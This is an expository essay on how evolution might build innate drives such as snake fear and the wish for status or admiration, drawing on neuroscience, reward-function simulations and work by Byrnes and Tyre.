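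Studies of children also suggest that people inherit a readiness to notice snakes and learn about them, but perhaps not the fear itself. LoBue and DeLoache (2008) found that children aged three to five could pick out a snake among flowers faster than a flower among snakes. In 2009 DeLoache and LoBue showed films of snakes and other animals to babies between 7 and 18 months old. The babies looked longer at the snakes when they heard a frightened voice than when they heard a happy one, but the voice made no such difference for the other animals. In another experiment, without the voices, babies reacted no differently to snakes than to other animals.

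Some psychologists therefore think that only the visual system has an inborn bias. Snake-like and spider-like shapes attract attention, so an animal that becomes afraid near one is more likely to associate the fear with it. The genome would have to specify less for this than for a special connection between snakes and fear. But this account doesn't easily explain Cook and Mineka's control experiment, because extra attention to the snakes should also have helped the monkeys learn about food.

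### Evidence from the amygdala and hypothalamus

A rat that hears a tone just before each electric shock soon freezes when it hears the tone, and this learning depends on the amygdala. Johansen and colleagues (2010) recorded from neurons there and in the periaqueductal grey, a region of the brainstem. Neurons in both regions responded less to a shock once the rat had learned to expect it. Inactivating the periaqueductal grey weakened the amygdala's response to shocks and made the rats learn less. We would expect these results if the brainstem sends the amygdala something like the error *d* − *m*, which shrinks as the prediction improves.

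The hypothalamus can also supply a training signal. Kunwar and colleagues (2015) used light to activate hypothalamic neurons that drive defensive behaviour in mice. The mice froze or tried to escape, and they also learned to behave defensively from the experience, although nothing around them was threatening.

Words alone can make people afraid. Phelps and colleagues (2001) told people that they might get a shock when they saw a square of a certain colour. Nobody received one, but the square still produced bodily signs of fear and activity in the left amygdala. So a belief can activate the circuits for an evolutionarily old reaction. The experiment doesn't show how that link formed, because the participants had all learned about electric shocks years earlier.

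Byrnes's theory also requires many separate training signals, and fruit flies seem to have them. Marblestone reports that a fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the mushroom body, the brain region where it learns associations.

It is well established that brains have crude innate detectors and that the amygdala can attach an innate reaction to a new cue. Byrnes's claim that the same machinery attaches reactions to abstract social concepts is an extrapolation, though a fairly natural one given the experiment with the coloured square. His account of attention and learning rates is more of a conjecture, as is the single signal for "thinking of a conspecific". Byrnes says he is most confident about the detectors and predictors and somewhat less confident about attention.

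He is also unsure where these parts are. He places most of the predictors in the amygdala and two neighbouring regions, and guesses that the signal for other people is in the medial preoptic area of the hypothalamus. He suggests looking for that signal by locating an innate face detector and then testing each place the detector sends signals to. Marblestone thinks testing the theory properly would take very large brain-mapping projects and probably more than a few years.

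### Predictors that train other predictors

Once a predictor works, its output can train another. Marblestone describes a computer model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman (2012) that learns to detect the direction of someone's gaze in this way, starting with an innate detector for events in which one object makes another move. The object that causes the movement is often a hand, so these events can train a hand detector. Because people tend to look at what their hands are doing, the learner can then use the position of a hand, with the help of an innate face detector, as a label for where the eyes are pointing. A child who can follow a gaze can attend to the same things as her parents, which helps her imitate them and work out what they are thinking.

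Each step depends on the ones before it. For example, if a child's parents usually looked away from what they were handling, her hand detector would develop normally, but she would learn to misread their gaze.

Cannell suggests a similar chain for jealousy. Innate detectors first help attach attraction to a particular person. Other cues, such as smiling, laughter, touching and eye contact, then help pick out the concept "the person I want is attracted to someone else". He has no experiment to support this, but he points out that people get angry at inanimate objects much more readily than they get jealous of them. That would make sense if crude cues are enough to trigger anger, while jealousy requires a learned attraction to a particular person.

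## Evolved reward functions in simulation

Learned predictors could attach a reward to a concept such as rank. But natural selection would favour circuits that do this only if animals that found rank rewarding in itself left more descendants than animals that had to learn what rank is good for. The same applies to a store of food, or any other means to survival and reproduction. It isn't obvious what a separate reward would add for an animal that could already pursue these things as means. Researchers have studied this with simulated agents, either by letting reward functions evolve or by testing thousands of them.

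### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, distinguished fitness from reward. Fitness measures how well an agent did over its whole life, and the reward signal the agent learns from doesn't have to match it.

Let *A* be a learner and *R* the set of reward functions it could have. Environments come from a distribution *P*. When *A* lives in one of them with the reward function *r*, the result is a life history *h*, whose fitness is *F*(*h*). The average fitness that *r* produces is

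*V*(*r*) = 𝔼[*F*(*h*)],

where the average covers both the environments in *P* and the chance events of each life. The optimal reward function is then

*r*ₒₚₜ = arg max *V*(*r*), for *r* in *R*.

The optimal reward function is the one that leads a learner to gain the most fitness over its life, averaged across the environments the learner might be born into.

*R* always includes a fitness-based reward function, which gives reward whenever fitness rises, so the optimal reward function can't do worse than that one. The learner and the environments determine whether it does better and, if so, what it rewards.

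### Thirst and closed boxes

In the first experiment, an agent lived for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. The locations of food and water varied between environments but stayed fixed during a life. The agent's fitness rose by one each time it ate. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but the agent couldn't eat while thirsty, and after it drank, thirst had a 10% chance of returning at each step. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, which could depend only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty.

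Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based reward made thirst unpleasant. The best one gave a hungry agent −0.05 if it was also thirsty and −0.01 if it wasn't. The size of this gap mattered, because agents with a much stronger dislike of thirst drank so often that they didn't eat enough. The reward function didn't specify where the water was, so each agent had to learn its location.

The second experiment rewarded an act rather than a bodily state. The grid had two boxes, and while food was available, a closed box always contained some. An agent had to open the box and eat on the very next step, before the food escaped. An open box had a 10% chance of closing at each step. In one version, food was available throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the other, the agent lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half, a bit like a childhood in which the agent's actions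 can't yet affect its fitness.

The researchers searched 54,000 reward functions for each version. The table shows the best ones.

| Situation | Food throughout life | Food only in the second half |
|---|---|---|
| Has just eaten, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Has just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, has just opened a box | 0.1 or 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, has not just opened a box | −0.05 to −0.01 | −0.05 |

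Both functions give a higher reward for opening a box than for doing nothing, even when the box contains no food. In the second version, agents with this reward spent the first 10,000 steps learning to find and open the boxes, and ate at close to their full rate as soon as food appeared. Agents with the best fitness-based reward had to start learning when the food appeared.

The reward also changed which strategy the agents learned. Agents with the fitness-based reward mostly waited beside one box until it closed, while those with the best reward ran back and forth between the two boxes and ate more. Agents with some other reward functions kept both boxes open even more of the time but often didn't stop to eat.

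These very simple learners stored a separate value for each action in each situation, so they couldn't reason that boxes contain food. The researchers also chose how often the boxes closed so that running between them would be worthwhile. The experiments therefore show that rewarding a means to an end can help, but not how often it would help an animal with a better brain.

### An agent with a faulty world model

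A planning agent can need this kind of help too if its world model is wrong. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, put such an agent on a three-by-three grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm sat at the end of one corridor, and the agent could see it only from there. Once the agent ate it, a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other two.

The agent built its model as though its current observation told it everything relevant, so it kept expecting worms where it had found them before. The researchers gave it the reward

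*r* = *a* × *f* + *b* × (1 − 1/*c*),

where *f* is 1 if it has just eaten and 0 otherwise, and *c* is the number of steps since it last took the same action in the same situation. The second term rewards doing something it hasn't done recently.

With a reward for eating alone, agents ate an average of 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps, because most of them got stuck. Agents that moved at random ate 61. Agents with the best reward, which weighted eating at *a* = 0.147 and novelty at *b* = 0.989, ate 409. They earned about 0.89 for taking an action after a gap of ten steps, six times as much as for eating a worm. They still had the wrong model, but the novelty reward kept them searching. Sorg, Singh and Lewis argue more generally in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that well-designed internal rewards can make up for a learner's limits.

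Novelty is an unusually easy target for an innate drive. An innate circuit could apply the same rule to every pattern in the world model, measuring how recently it was last active without representing what it stands for. Rank is harder to target because a thought about being promoted has no general property, such as being recent or rare, that separates it from thoughts about everything else.

### When a reward for a means pays

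Singh and colleagues quote the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who reached a similar conclusion from theory. They argue that an agent that fully understood the causes and statistics of its world would do best by caring only about how many descendants it had. Without that understanding, it can do better by also valuing intermediate things such as food and sex. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, a study that evolved reward functions as small programs, suggests that searching for a better reward might be especially useful in problems with varied environments, changing environments, or short lives.

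A rough calculation shows how these conditions interact. Suppose that a learner rewarded only for eating needs 2,000 steps to discover a useful means, and that one with a built-in reward for the means needs 500. Either gains 1 unit of fitness per step from then on. In a tenth of environments the means is useless, and the second learner wastes 0.2 units per step on it for life. If a life lasts *T* steps and *T* is at least 2,000, the built-in reward adds

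0.9 × (2,000 − 500) − 0.1 × 0.2 × *T* = 1,350 − 0.02*T*.

This is positive for lives of up to 67,500 steps and negative for longer ones, because the head start gives a fixed benefit while the waste keeps accumulating. If the means is useless in half of environments, the limit falls to 7,500 steps. If the first learner needs only 600 steps to discover the means, the limit falls to 4,500.

People live long and plan well, which weakens the case for building in a reward for rank, but the delay before rank brings its benefits strengthens it. A child's standing may matter most for reproduction many years later, and a child who waited until then to start learning how to win respect would be like the agents that had never practised opening boxes.

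Programmers sometimes add "shaping" rewards to speed up learning. These leave the agent's best strategy unchanged, and their effect disappears as the agent learns. Singh and colleagues point out that in the boxes experiment, such a reward might fade before the food arrived. The rewards their search found are permanent, so an agent with one of them would keep opening boxes even if they stayed empty forever.

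Animals seem to have permanent rewards of this kind for exploring. In experiments, a signal an animal has learned to associate with food gradually stops being rewarding unless food sometimes follows it, but the chance to explore stays rewarding without being paired with food. In principle, researchers could test the wish for admiration in the same way. If the wish persisted, that would only suggest that the reward is permanent, because a learned reward can also last if the predictor stops learning when the original cue is absent.

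### A reward for useless coins

A permanent reward becomes dangerous when the behavior it rewards stops improving fitness. Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, simulated a population of creatures that ate plants, reproduced and lived for up to 200 seconds. They also got a reward for picking up coins, which had no benefit. A few coins were harmless, but as Bailey added more, the creatures spent so much time collecting them that they starved or failed to reproduce. All 80 populations with fixed rewards died out. In 40 of these, the creatures kept learning throughout, but this didn't save them because they were still learning to pursue the same rewards.

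In other runs the rewards could change. A mother compared how much reward of each kind she had received with an inherited expectation for her age. Her offspring inherited a slightly stronger reward of that kind if she had received more than expected, and a slightly weaker one if she had received less. The reward for a coin fell from 0.3 to about 0.03 or 0.04, and 18 of 22 populations survived. When the creatures' bodies could also evolve, 9 of 12 populations survived a slow increase in coins, but none of 12 survived a fast one.

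Bailey also tried coins that provided energy and made reproduction more likely. Food had sustained the creatures at the start, but the reward for picking up coins rose to its maximum of 1 and largely displaced the reward for eating, which fell from 0.3 to 0.13 or less.

The mothers passed on changes based on their own experience, so these results, like those of Shuvaev and colleagues, don't show what natural selection would do on its own. The failure of the fixed rewards is more relevant to genomes. An innate drive for one form of wealth would risk the same failure, since what counts as wealth can change much faster than genes do.

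### Evaluation and behaviour that evolve together

Ackley and Littman (1991) simulated evolution rather than trying every reward function in a list. Each member of their population inherited two neural networks, one that chose actions and one that evaluated the results and trained the first. According to *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* (Batali and Grundy, 1996), the evaluating network's task was easy because its inputs included the agent's health and energy, which determined which agents reproduced and which died.

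The two networks helped each other at first. Agents with a good evaluating network learned useful behaviour, and selection then favoured those born closer to that behaviour, which is known as the Baldwin effect. But once the agents were born able to avoid carnivores, it hardly mattered whether their evaluating network rated carnivores correctly. Selection can shape a drive only as far as the drive affects what animals do, so the evaluating network became badly adapted. The population eventually died out.

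Batali and Grundy gave the evaluating network a harder task. Their three worlds each had 16 states and four actions, and the agents received each state as four binary digits, with nothing to indicate which states were good. Learning reliably improved fitness in only one world. There, agents that could learn reached an average fitness of 0.63 after 200 generations, compared with 0.44 for agents with fixed behaviour, where 1 would mean visiting only the best states. In that world, good states were fairly easy to recognise and the results of actions fairly easy to predict, but the right action was harder to specify directly. Evolution could therefore supply a rough evaluation of states, which learning could use to find actions that led to good ones.

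In this world, the correlation between the evolved evaluations and fitness reached only a little over 0.7. Some of the evaluations' differences from fitness improved the agents' behaviour, much as a reward for opening boxes does.

*Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2024) simulated evolution without a fitness score. Agents that kept up their energy lived longer and had more children, and each child inherited its parent's reward function with mutations. Positive rewards for food evolved, as expected. Rewards for movement were slightly negative in some cases and strongly positive in others, even though enjoying movement can make an agent too active to forage efficiently. So selection doesn't always produce the reward a designer would choose.

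### The features a reward can refer to

In nearly all of these simulations, the experimenter decided what the reward could depend on. Every boxes agent had a signal for "this box is half open" from the start of its life, in the same place, so the search only had to find a good reward value for it. If somebody added a signal for "has high rank" to a simulated group in which rank brought food, a search would probably give that signal a positive reward value, but no newborn brain has such a signal.

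Bailey's creatures had the same advantage because their reward function already had an entry for coins. In one experiment, they had never encountered a coin, and their reward for one started at 0.001. When helpful coins appeared, the reward rose to 1. Without that entry, the best available reward would have had to depend on some other signal that usually accompanied coins, as a smile accompanies approval.

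One of Batali and Grundy's designs comes closer to a reward that depends on learned knowledge. Each agent trained a network to predict the state that an action would lead to, and an inherited network then rated the predicted state. In the world where learning helped, these agents averaged 0.55, compared with 0.38 for similar agents that couldn't learn. Their predictions became slightly less accurate over the generations even as their fitness rose, and the errors helped the agents choose actions.

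However, training made each output of the prediction network match a particular digit of the next state. The third output, for example, meant the same thing in every agent, so an inherited network could use it. The units in the middle of the prediction network, which are more like learned concepts, did not have a fixed meaning across agents. Connecting the evaluating network to those units would have posed a problem much closer to the genome's.

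In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2020), Zheng, Oh and colleagues replaced the experimenter's list of features with a neural network that computed the reward from everything that had happened so far in an agent's life. They adjusted the network over many lifetimes so that a new agent learning only from this reward would do as well as possible at the real task. In one task, an invisible goal stayed in the same place throughout each life. The network came to reward searching until the agent found the goal, and returning to it afterwards. A different type of learner could also use the same reward. But the network developed its features over many lifetimes, from observations in a fixed format, and didn't use concepts that each agent had formed for itself.

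The optimal reward problem allows rewards that depend on learned concepts such as rank, since *R* can include functions of an agent's entire history. A more demanding simulation would give every agent a world model that starts out random and a predictor that takes input from it. Evolution would control only which innate signal trains the predictor and how strongly the predictor's output counts as reward. If agents in a group where rank brought food then evolved to want rank, they would have done so without anyone supplying the concept.

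## How a drive for rank could be built

A simulation of that kind would need an innate signal that occurs more often when an agent's rank is high. Such a signal is hard to find in people, partly because a person has a rank only in relation to others. In *Social status part 2/2*, Byrnes treats status as a group's tacit, shared understanding of how far someone can lead in a given setting without the others pushing back. By leading, he means getting your way when people want different things, as when one person wants pizza and another wants sushi. No sense organ can detect a shared understanding, but people can usually see and hear behaviour that accompanies it.

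### Dominance, prestige and their cues

Henrich and Gil-White (2001), in *The evolution of prestige*, distinguished dominance, which rests on threat, from prestige, which they defined as freely given deference. They explained prestige by the value of learning from others. Natural selection favoured people who could pick out the most successful members of their group and copy them. They proposed that these learners also evolved a tendency to flatter the people they copied, which let them stay close and copy in more detail. For example, a boy who carries the best hunter's spears can watch how the hunter tracks. Redhead, Hurtado Manyoma and colleagues (2025) start from the same distinction in *Social and economic consequences of prestige and dominance*, a study of social networks in rural Colombia.

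Dominance doesn't always go to the strongest. Zeng and colleagues explain why with the Hawk–Dove game, in which two animals find the same food and each can fight for it or hold back. If neither fights, they share the food, and if only one fights, that one takes it all. Suppose the food is worth 4, and when both fight, the loser suffers an injury worth −10. Each fighter then averages (4 − 10)/2 = −3. Now suppose every animal follows the rule of fighting if it arrived first and giving way otherwise. Each arrives first half the time, so each averages 2. An animal that always fights gets 4 when it arrives first and averages −3 when it doesn't, for an overall average of 0.5. Because this is worse than following the rule, the rule lasts. The rule can also use age or time spent in the group instead of order of arrival. An animal may therefore rank high because of a convention, and a genome can't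 supply a detector for every convention a group might adopt.

Zeng and colleagues report that people judge others as more dominant if they are physically imposing, take up space, tilt their heads down and speak in a low voice. They judge others as more prestigious if they raise their heads, hold their chests upright, smile and speak in a higher voice. Judgements of dominance form at first sight, and a conversation afterwards barely changes them. But these cues concern somebody else's rank, so they help a person decide whom to avoid and whom to copy. A drive for rank needs cues to your own rank, which come from how others behave, such as whether they look at you, lower their bodies or let you go first. Being looked at doesn't distinguish dominance from prestige, because both attract attention. Giving way is a better cue, although people also give way for reasons unrelated to rank.

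Infants of 6 to 10 months already use some of these cues and expect the larger and stronger party to get its way. Before their first birthday, they also expect A to dominate C if A dominates B and B dominates C. Zeng and colleagues think these abilities probably have a genetic basis that humans share with other primates. But a ten-month-old has had months to watch large things push small ones aside, so the early age doesn't rule out learning. These expectations also don't show that babies want to be the one who wins.

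Researchers disagree about how much dominance still matters among adults. Hunter-gatherers ridicule, shun or kill bullies, and weapons make this less risky. In a survey across large-scale societies, people rated the ability to harm others as having little or no effect on social influence once the researchers controlled for the ability to benefit others. Zeng and colleagues object that the wording favoured prestige, and that some translations of "social influence" used a word for prestige. They also reanalysed 46 studies from 33 non-industrial societies and found that men had more surviving children if they were physically formidable (an effect of 0.18, on a scale close to a correlation) or good hunters (0.30). But strength and meat can help a family without raising anyone's rank, so this is fairly indirect evidence that natural selection favoured rank.

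### Reading what someone else feels

Byrnes proposes that the genome builds in two drives, one to feel liked or admired and one to feel feared, rather than a drive to lead. He thinks that people who satisfy these drives tend to end up leading. Children seem to make a similar distinction. By age five, British and Chinese children mostly associate prestige with being liked and dominance with being feared, and by ten they hardly ever confuse the two. Both drives depend on other people's feelings, so Byrnes first has to explain how an innate circuit could respond to them.

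Feelings have an advantage over most things people think about. If a man thinks that Zoe is looking at a saxophone, his hypothalamus can do nothing with the thought, because no innate circuit has a signal for saxophones. But innate circuits do have signals for pleasure, pain and alarm, each with its own neural address. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes uses this to get from the man's own feelings to Zoe's:

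1. The man's cortex learns patterns that stand for his own feelings, such as "pleased". A predictor takes these patterns as input and learns to forecast his innate pleasure signal. It learns only while he is attending to his own body, so the lesson is close to trivial: when he feels pleased, the pleasure signal is on.
2. Zoe walks in. Innate detectors respond to her face or voice and turn on the signal for "thinking of a conspecific", and his attention moves to her.
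3. The same signal makes him stop attending to his own bodily state for a fraction of a second. The patterns for feelings no longer have to match his body, so they settle into whatever fits the rest of his thought, which is about Zoe. If she looks delighted, "pleased" becomes active.
4. The predictor responds to "pleased" as it always has. Its learning is off, so the mismatch with the man's own mood doesn't change it.
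5. An innate circuit receives the forecast of pleasure together with the signal for another person. The combination means that somebody else seems pleased.

This works only if the world model uses the same pattern for "I am pleased" and "she is pleased". It also needs more than one predictor for the same innate signal. Suppose Zoe is a tyrannical boss. A predictor with visual input will learn to associate the sight of her with the man's own stress. A predictor with input from the patterns for feelings will respond to whether Zoe herself seems stressed. His innate circuits can then receive both pieces of information at once.

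Step 3 is the most speculative. Byrnes warns that people rarely notice shifts of attention this short, even in hindsight. That may well be true, but then nobody can check the step by introspection.

Whether Zoe's pleasure is rewarding depends on two more innate signals. One runs from enemy to friend. The other is momentary arousal, which tracks how much seems to be at stake in dealing with her. Byrnes gives no formula, but a simple version of the reward is

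*r* = *k* × *a* × *f* × *p*.

Here *k* is 1 when the man is thinking of another person and 0 otherwise, and *a* is his arousal, from 0 to 1. The friend–enemy signal *f* and the other person's apparent pleasure or displeasure *p* both run from −1 to 1. If *a* is 0.5, the reward is 0.4 when a friend with *f* = 0.8 is delighted (*p* = 1). It is −0.3 when a rival with *f* = −0.6 is delighted and 0.3 when that rival is miserable (*p* = −1), so the same circuit would produce both compassion and spite.

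Other circuits have to set *f*, and Byrnes leaves most of them unspecified. He suggests that one moves a person towards "friend" when thoughts of that person go with good things, such as food when hungry. Some evidence for a circuit like this in rats is that they release trapped rats, but only ones they are friendly towards. Byrnes concedes that a simpler mechanism could explain this help, such as rats finding another rat's happy squeak rewarding.

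### How eye contact produces a wish to be admired

So far the circuit only makes people want their friends to be happy and their enemies miserable. Byrnes argues that it also makes them want to be admired, because it is most active when the other person is probably thinking about them. When Zoe looks the man in the eye, for example, an innate detector responds strongly. Newborns prefer direct gaze, which fits the idea of such a detector. The same happens when she turns to face him or says "hey" to get his attention, so people born blind could acquire the desire through voices. If she seems pleased at these moments, he gets a large reward, and his brain comes to value the thought that Zoe is pleased with him.

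Some made-up numbers show how much this depends on arousal. Suppose a woman sees pleased friends 80 times a day. In 20 cases the friend is looking at her, and her arousal is 1. In the other 60 the friend is busy with somebody else, and her arousal is 0.1. She gets 20 units of reward when the friend is attending to her and 6 when the friend isn't, so 77% of her reward comes with attention. Another woman avoids eye contact and makes it only four times, with an arousal of 1, but even a voice across the room raises her arousal to 0.6. She gets 4 units with attention and 36 from the 60 cases without it, so only 10% of her reward comes with attention. The first woman should develop a stronger wish to be admired and the second stronger compassion, although they inherited the same circuit.

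Byrnes uses this to explain why compassion and the wish for admiration aren't closely correlated across people. He suggests that many autistic people avoid eye contact because they find it overwhelming, and that this leaves their wish for admiration weak compared with their compassion. He also expects people with low arousal, such as thrill-seekers, to have a stronger drive for status relative to their compassion, though he hasn't checked this.

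A weakness of this account is that the circuit gets no information about why Zoe is pleased. If she catches the man's eye while laughing at someone else's joke, he gets the same reward as if she were laughing at his. To learn the right lesson, his brain would have to learn that "she is pleased with me" predicts the reward better than "a cheerful person is looking at me", and the circuit doesn't guarantee that it will. Some of the wish to be admired might then be a wish for cheerful company.

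Byrnes now thinks that how much people want someone's admiration depends on how high the stakes feel with that person, whether or not they admire that person. He used to think that people most want to be admired by those they themselves admire. His nine-year-old son craved his parents' laughter and praise but hardly cared that a four-year-old idolised him. A boss's approval can matter a great deal to someone who likes her only mildly. Byrnes also thinks that tall people automatically produce some arousal in others, because they could win a fight.

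Byrnes's earlier example of Tom Hanks and the obscure official fits the new version less easily, because by one measure the stakes are higher with the official, who could help him more. Byrnes could answer that meeting a film star is more exciting. But then "stakes" has to mean whatever raises arousal, and researchers would need to measure arousal separately to test the claim.

### The wish to be feared

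Byrnes explains the wish to be feared in much the same way. A predictor trained on your own fear or submission detects these states in someone else, and a second circuit turns its output into a reward. Arousal makes the reward larger, and eye contact again ensures that the strongest rewards come when the other person is afraid of *you*. The wish to be feared has an evolutionary advantage because an animal that others submit to gets food and mates without fighting.

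Byrnes's first version of the circuit would sometimes misfire. If a bully threatened you and a friend, you would enjoy seeing your friend cower. To prevent this, he suggests switching the circuit off whenever you are afraid yourself.

The circuit for compassion and spite already makes an enemy's fear rewarding, because fear is unpleasant, so the second circuit is needed mainly to explain why someone would enjoy being feared by people he doesn't hate. Zeng and colleagues report that when members of a group rate each other, dominance and prestige are usually almost uncorrelated. This could be because people pursue them out of separate drives, or because they take different talents.

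### Approval Reward

In two posts from November 2025, Byrnes works out what the compassion and spite circuit would do in everyday life. He names four effects, which differ by whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and whether that person's feelings are about oneself.

| | The other person's feelings in general | The other person's feelings about oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: their happiness is pleasant | Approval Reward: their approval is pleasant |
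| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: their misery is pleasant | Provocation Reward: their annoyance is pleasant |

He renamed the drive to feel liked or admired "Approval Reward" because he now sees prestige-seeking as only one of its effects. A woman bringing Zoe good news may look forward to Zoe's happiness at hearing it without thinking about rising in Zoe's esteem. The same reward makes people seek credit, avoid blame and follow the norms of those they look up to. For example, a 13-year-old copies the clothes of 17-year-olds and ignores what 40-year-olds think.

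The main addition is that the predictors respond to thoughts as well as to people in the room, so someone can get a little Approval Reward by imagining how he looks to a friend. Byrnes thinks that most people do this perhaps 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing, and that the result is what we call pride. This would explain why the man on the radio forum enjoys writing his next three answers before anyone has read them, and why people usually feel some reluctance to break a norm even when nobody will find out.

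This works only if the predictors stop learning while a person imagines things. Reddan, Wager and Schiller's study of imagined sounds makes that doubtful.

A reader of the posts questioned whether Approval Reward can explain why people punish others for breaking norms. Punishing a liar wins approval from honest people only if they already take punishment as a sign that the punisher values honesty, so somebody must first have punished for another reason. Byrnes agreed that this needed a second step. He suggested that people first get angry at anyone who makes their lives worse, as when one sister pushes for sushi and the other misses out on pizza. Everyone then learns that anger at a thing signals dislike of it, and people can start using anger to show what they stand for. He hasn't worked out in detail how one sister comes to treat the other as an enemy.

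Nobody has found the groups of neurons that this account requires. By analogy with the neurons for hunger and fullness, Byrnes guesses that the friend–enemy signal comes from two groups somewhere in the medial hypothalamus that inhibit each other. He thinks the predictor of other people's feelings may be in the medial prefrontal or cingulate cortex. The May 2026 version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* still has "a sketch" in its title, and Byrnes calls his proposals for particular social drives "oversimplified at best" and much more speculative than the detectors and predictors they depend on.

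### Tyre's argument that the target is status itself

In *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, Eli Tyre argues that evolution did something more impressive than build a drive for a feeling. He is responding to a common explanation of why people don't try to leave as many descendants as possible. According to this explanation, no ancestor had the concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could only build in tastes for things close to the senses, such as sugar and orgasms. Contraception later allowed people to keep having sex without reproducing.

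Tyre argues that status is a counterexample, because people pursue it through markers that our ancestors never knew, such as citation counts. The brain somehow connected its general ability to plan with a concept it had to learn. He suggests that this connection evolved for status but not for fitness because a concept of status may have helped our ancestors more or been easier to build in.

Byrnes's proposal is a version of the second reason. An innate circuit can detect "she is pleased" because people use much the same pattern for another person's pleasure as for their own, and he says this wouldn't work for arbitrary concepts such as genetic fitness. If he is right, the drive is aimed at feelings, and Tyre's evidence for a drive aimed at status has another explanation.

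He made this point to Tyre using the example of a boy called Bob, who at lunch wants to sit at the cool kids' table and at dinner dreams of being a film star. Both wishes involve planning, but innate circuits could mark each imagined future as desirable without Bob having any concept that connects them. Similarly, a caveman could plan to get meat on some days and vegetables on others without having a general concept of eating.

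Tyre replied that people seek prestige in so many different settings that a single implicit concept, connected to planning, seems more likely than a collection of separate tendencies. This argument is weaker if the tendencies have something in common, and on Byrnes's account they do. The cool kids and the film audience would both be pleased with Bob, which could make his plans converge on status whether or not he has the concept. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would need a case in which someone could gain status without being able to imagine anyone's approval, but people are probably too good at imagining approval for such a case to be found.

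Tyre shared the worry that he had chosen the target after the fact. One reader asked whether the idea could predict if a man will spend this evening with his friends or stay late at work. Whichever he chooses, we can say afterwards that he did it for status. Another reader answered that the idea still makes a useful prediction, because most of what a person could do this evening would leave his status unchanged or lower it. But this prediction is weak, since hunger, affection and the wish for money also rule out most of what a person could do. A stronger test would define in advance what counts as status for a particular person, then check whether status predicts his choices better than his other motives do.

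People might also want status only because it brings influence, as Cannell believes. Byrnes agrees that everyone has an ordinary reason to lead, since leaders get more of what they want, such as pizza. He compares this with how people keep back from cliff edges, partly because they know what a fall would do and partly because they inherit a fear of heights. People avoid playing with loaded guns only because they know the danger, and with large harmless spiders only because of an inborn fear. If the desire for status is partly inborn, we should look for cases where people want status even though it is useless to them, just as they fear spiders that can't hurt them.

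Video games and obscure hobbies look like such cases. A reviewer of Tyre's essay argued that people pursue status in them even when doing so reduces their wider influence. For example, someone can spend years becoming the most respected player of a game that few other people have heard of. Like the Tom Hanks example, this is evidence against deliberate calculation but doesn't show that the wish is inborn.

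Tyre later called his essay badly written and restated its claim more narrowly. He thinks the common explanation of why evolution failed to align humans with its "goal", that it can't aim people at anything far from the senses, is wrong or at least incomplete. He doesn't think that evolution succeeded, or that his example makes it easy to align AI. Most of the replies don't refute this narrower claim. Even if the innate part of the wish for admiration consists of a few detectors and a circuit for other people's pleasure, a learned idea of what others think ends up guiding plans that take decades. But the narrower claim leaves out most of the original conclusion, because evolution could have achieved this without building in a drive for status itself.

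### What happens in the brain when people gain a reputation

Brain scans show that praise engages the same general reward system as other rewards. In *Processing of social and monetary rewards in the human striatum*, Izuma, Saito and Sadato (2008) scanned 19 people as they received money or learned that others thought well of them. Both activated overlapping parts of the striatum, one of the brain's main reward areas. They took this as support for a "common neural currency" for rewards. *For Love or Money* (Saxe and Haushofer, 2008), a comment on this study and another in the same issue, extended the idea to status.

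Social and monetary rewards could activate the same small brain region through different neurons. Wake and Izuma (2017), in *A common neural code for social and monetary rewards*, therefore looked at patterns of activity within the striatum. They argued that the two kinds of reward share a neural code as well as a location.

These results fit any account in which approval has become rewarding, so they don't help much in choosing between Byrnes, Tyre and ordinary reinforcement. Money also activates the striatum, and hardly anyone thinks we inherit a circuit for banknotes, which counts against using these results as evidence for an inborn drive. Stijovic, Siegel and colleagues, in *Defining Social Reward*, reviewed 384 experiments on people and animals and found that researchers don't agree on which social rewards are inborn and which are learned. They also note that human studies rely heavily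 on visual stimuli, while animal studies use live encounters. Byrnes's circuit should be most active when a real person makes eye contact, so scanning a volunteer who is alone may be a poor test of it.

*Social comparison affects reward-related brain activity in the human ventral striatum* describes another experiment, which is more relevant to rank. Pairs of people in adjacent scanners did the same estimation task and earned money for correct answers. The response in each person's striatum depended partly on how much the other person earned. Neither person was being admired, so this looks more like a response to relative standing than to approval. But the participants may have been reacting to fairness, which wouldn't require an interest in rank.

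### Pride and shame in blind athletes

Winners of a contest tend to throw up their arms and push out their chests, and losers tend to slump. Zeng and colleagues link the winner's display to the chimpanzee's bluff display, and the loser's to the crouching of submissive primates. *The spontaneous expression of pride and shame* (Tracy and Matsumoto, 2008) tested whether people learn these movements by watching others. It compared sighted, blind and congenitally blind athletes from more than 30 nations after victory or defeat at the Olympic or Paralympic Games.

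All three groups showed the pride display when they won. *Pride*, a chapter in a university textbook, reports that winners who were blind from birth raised their arms, clenched their fists and expanded their chests more than losers did. Athletes blind from birth also showed shame when they lost. Among sighted athletes, those from highly individualistic cultures showed less shame, and Tracy and Matsumoto suggest that some of them were suppressing it. They conclude that both displays are probably innate.

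People in isolated communities in Burkina Faso and Fiji also recognise the pride display, though somewhat less reliably than Westerners do, according to *The interpersonal and intrapsychic functions of the pride expression*. *The role of visual experience in the production of emotional facial expressions* reports that ten blind and ten sighted children under about four years old had similar spontaneous expressions of joy, anger and other emotions, but the study didn't include pride. A blind adult athlete could still have learned from a coach or parent how winners hold their arms, but it seems unlikely that so many people from so many countries were all taught the same thing.

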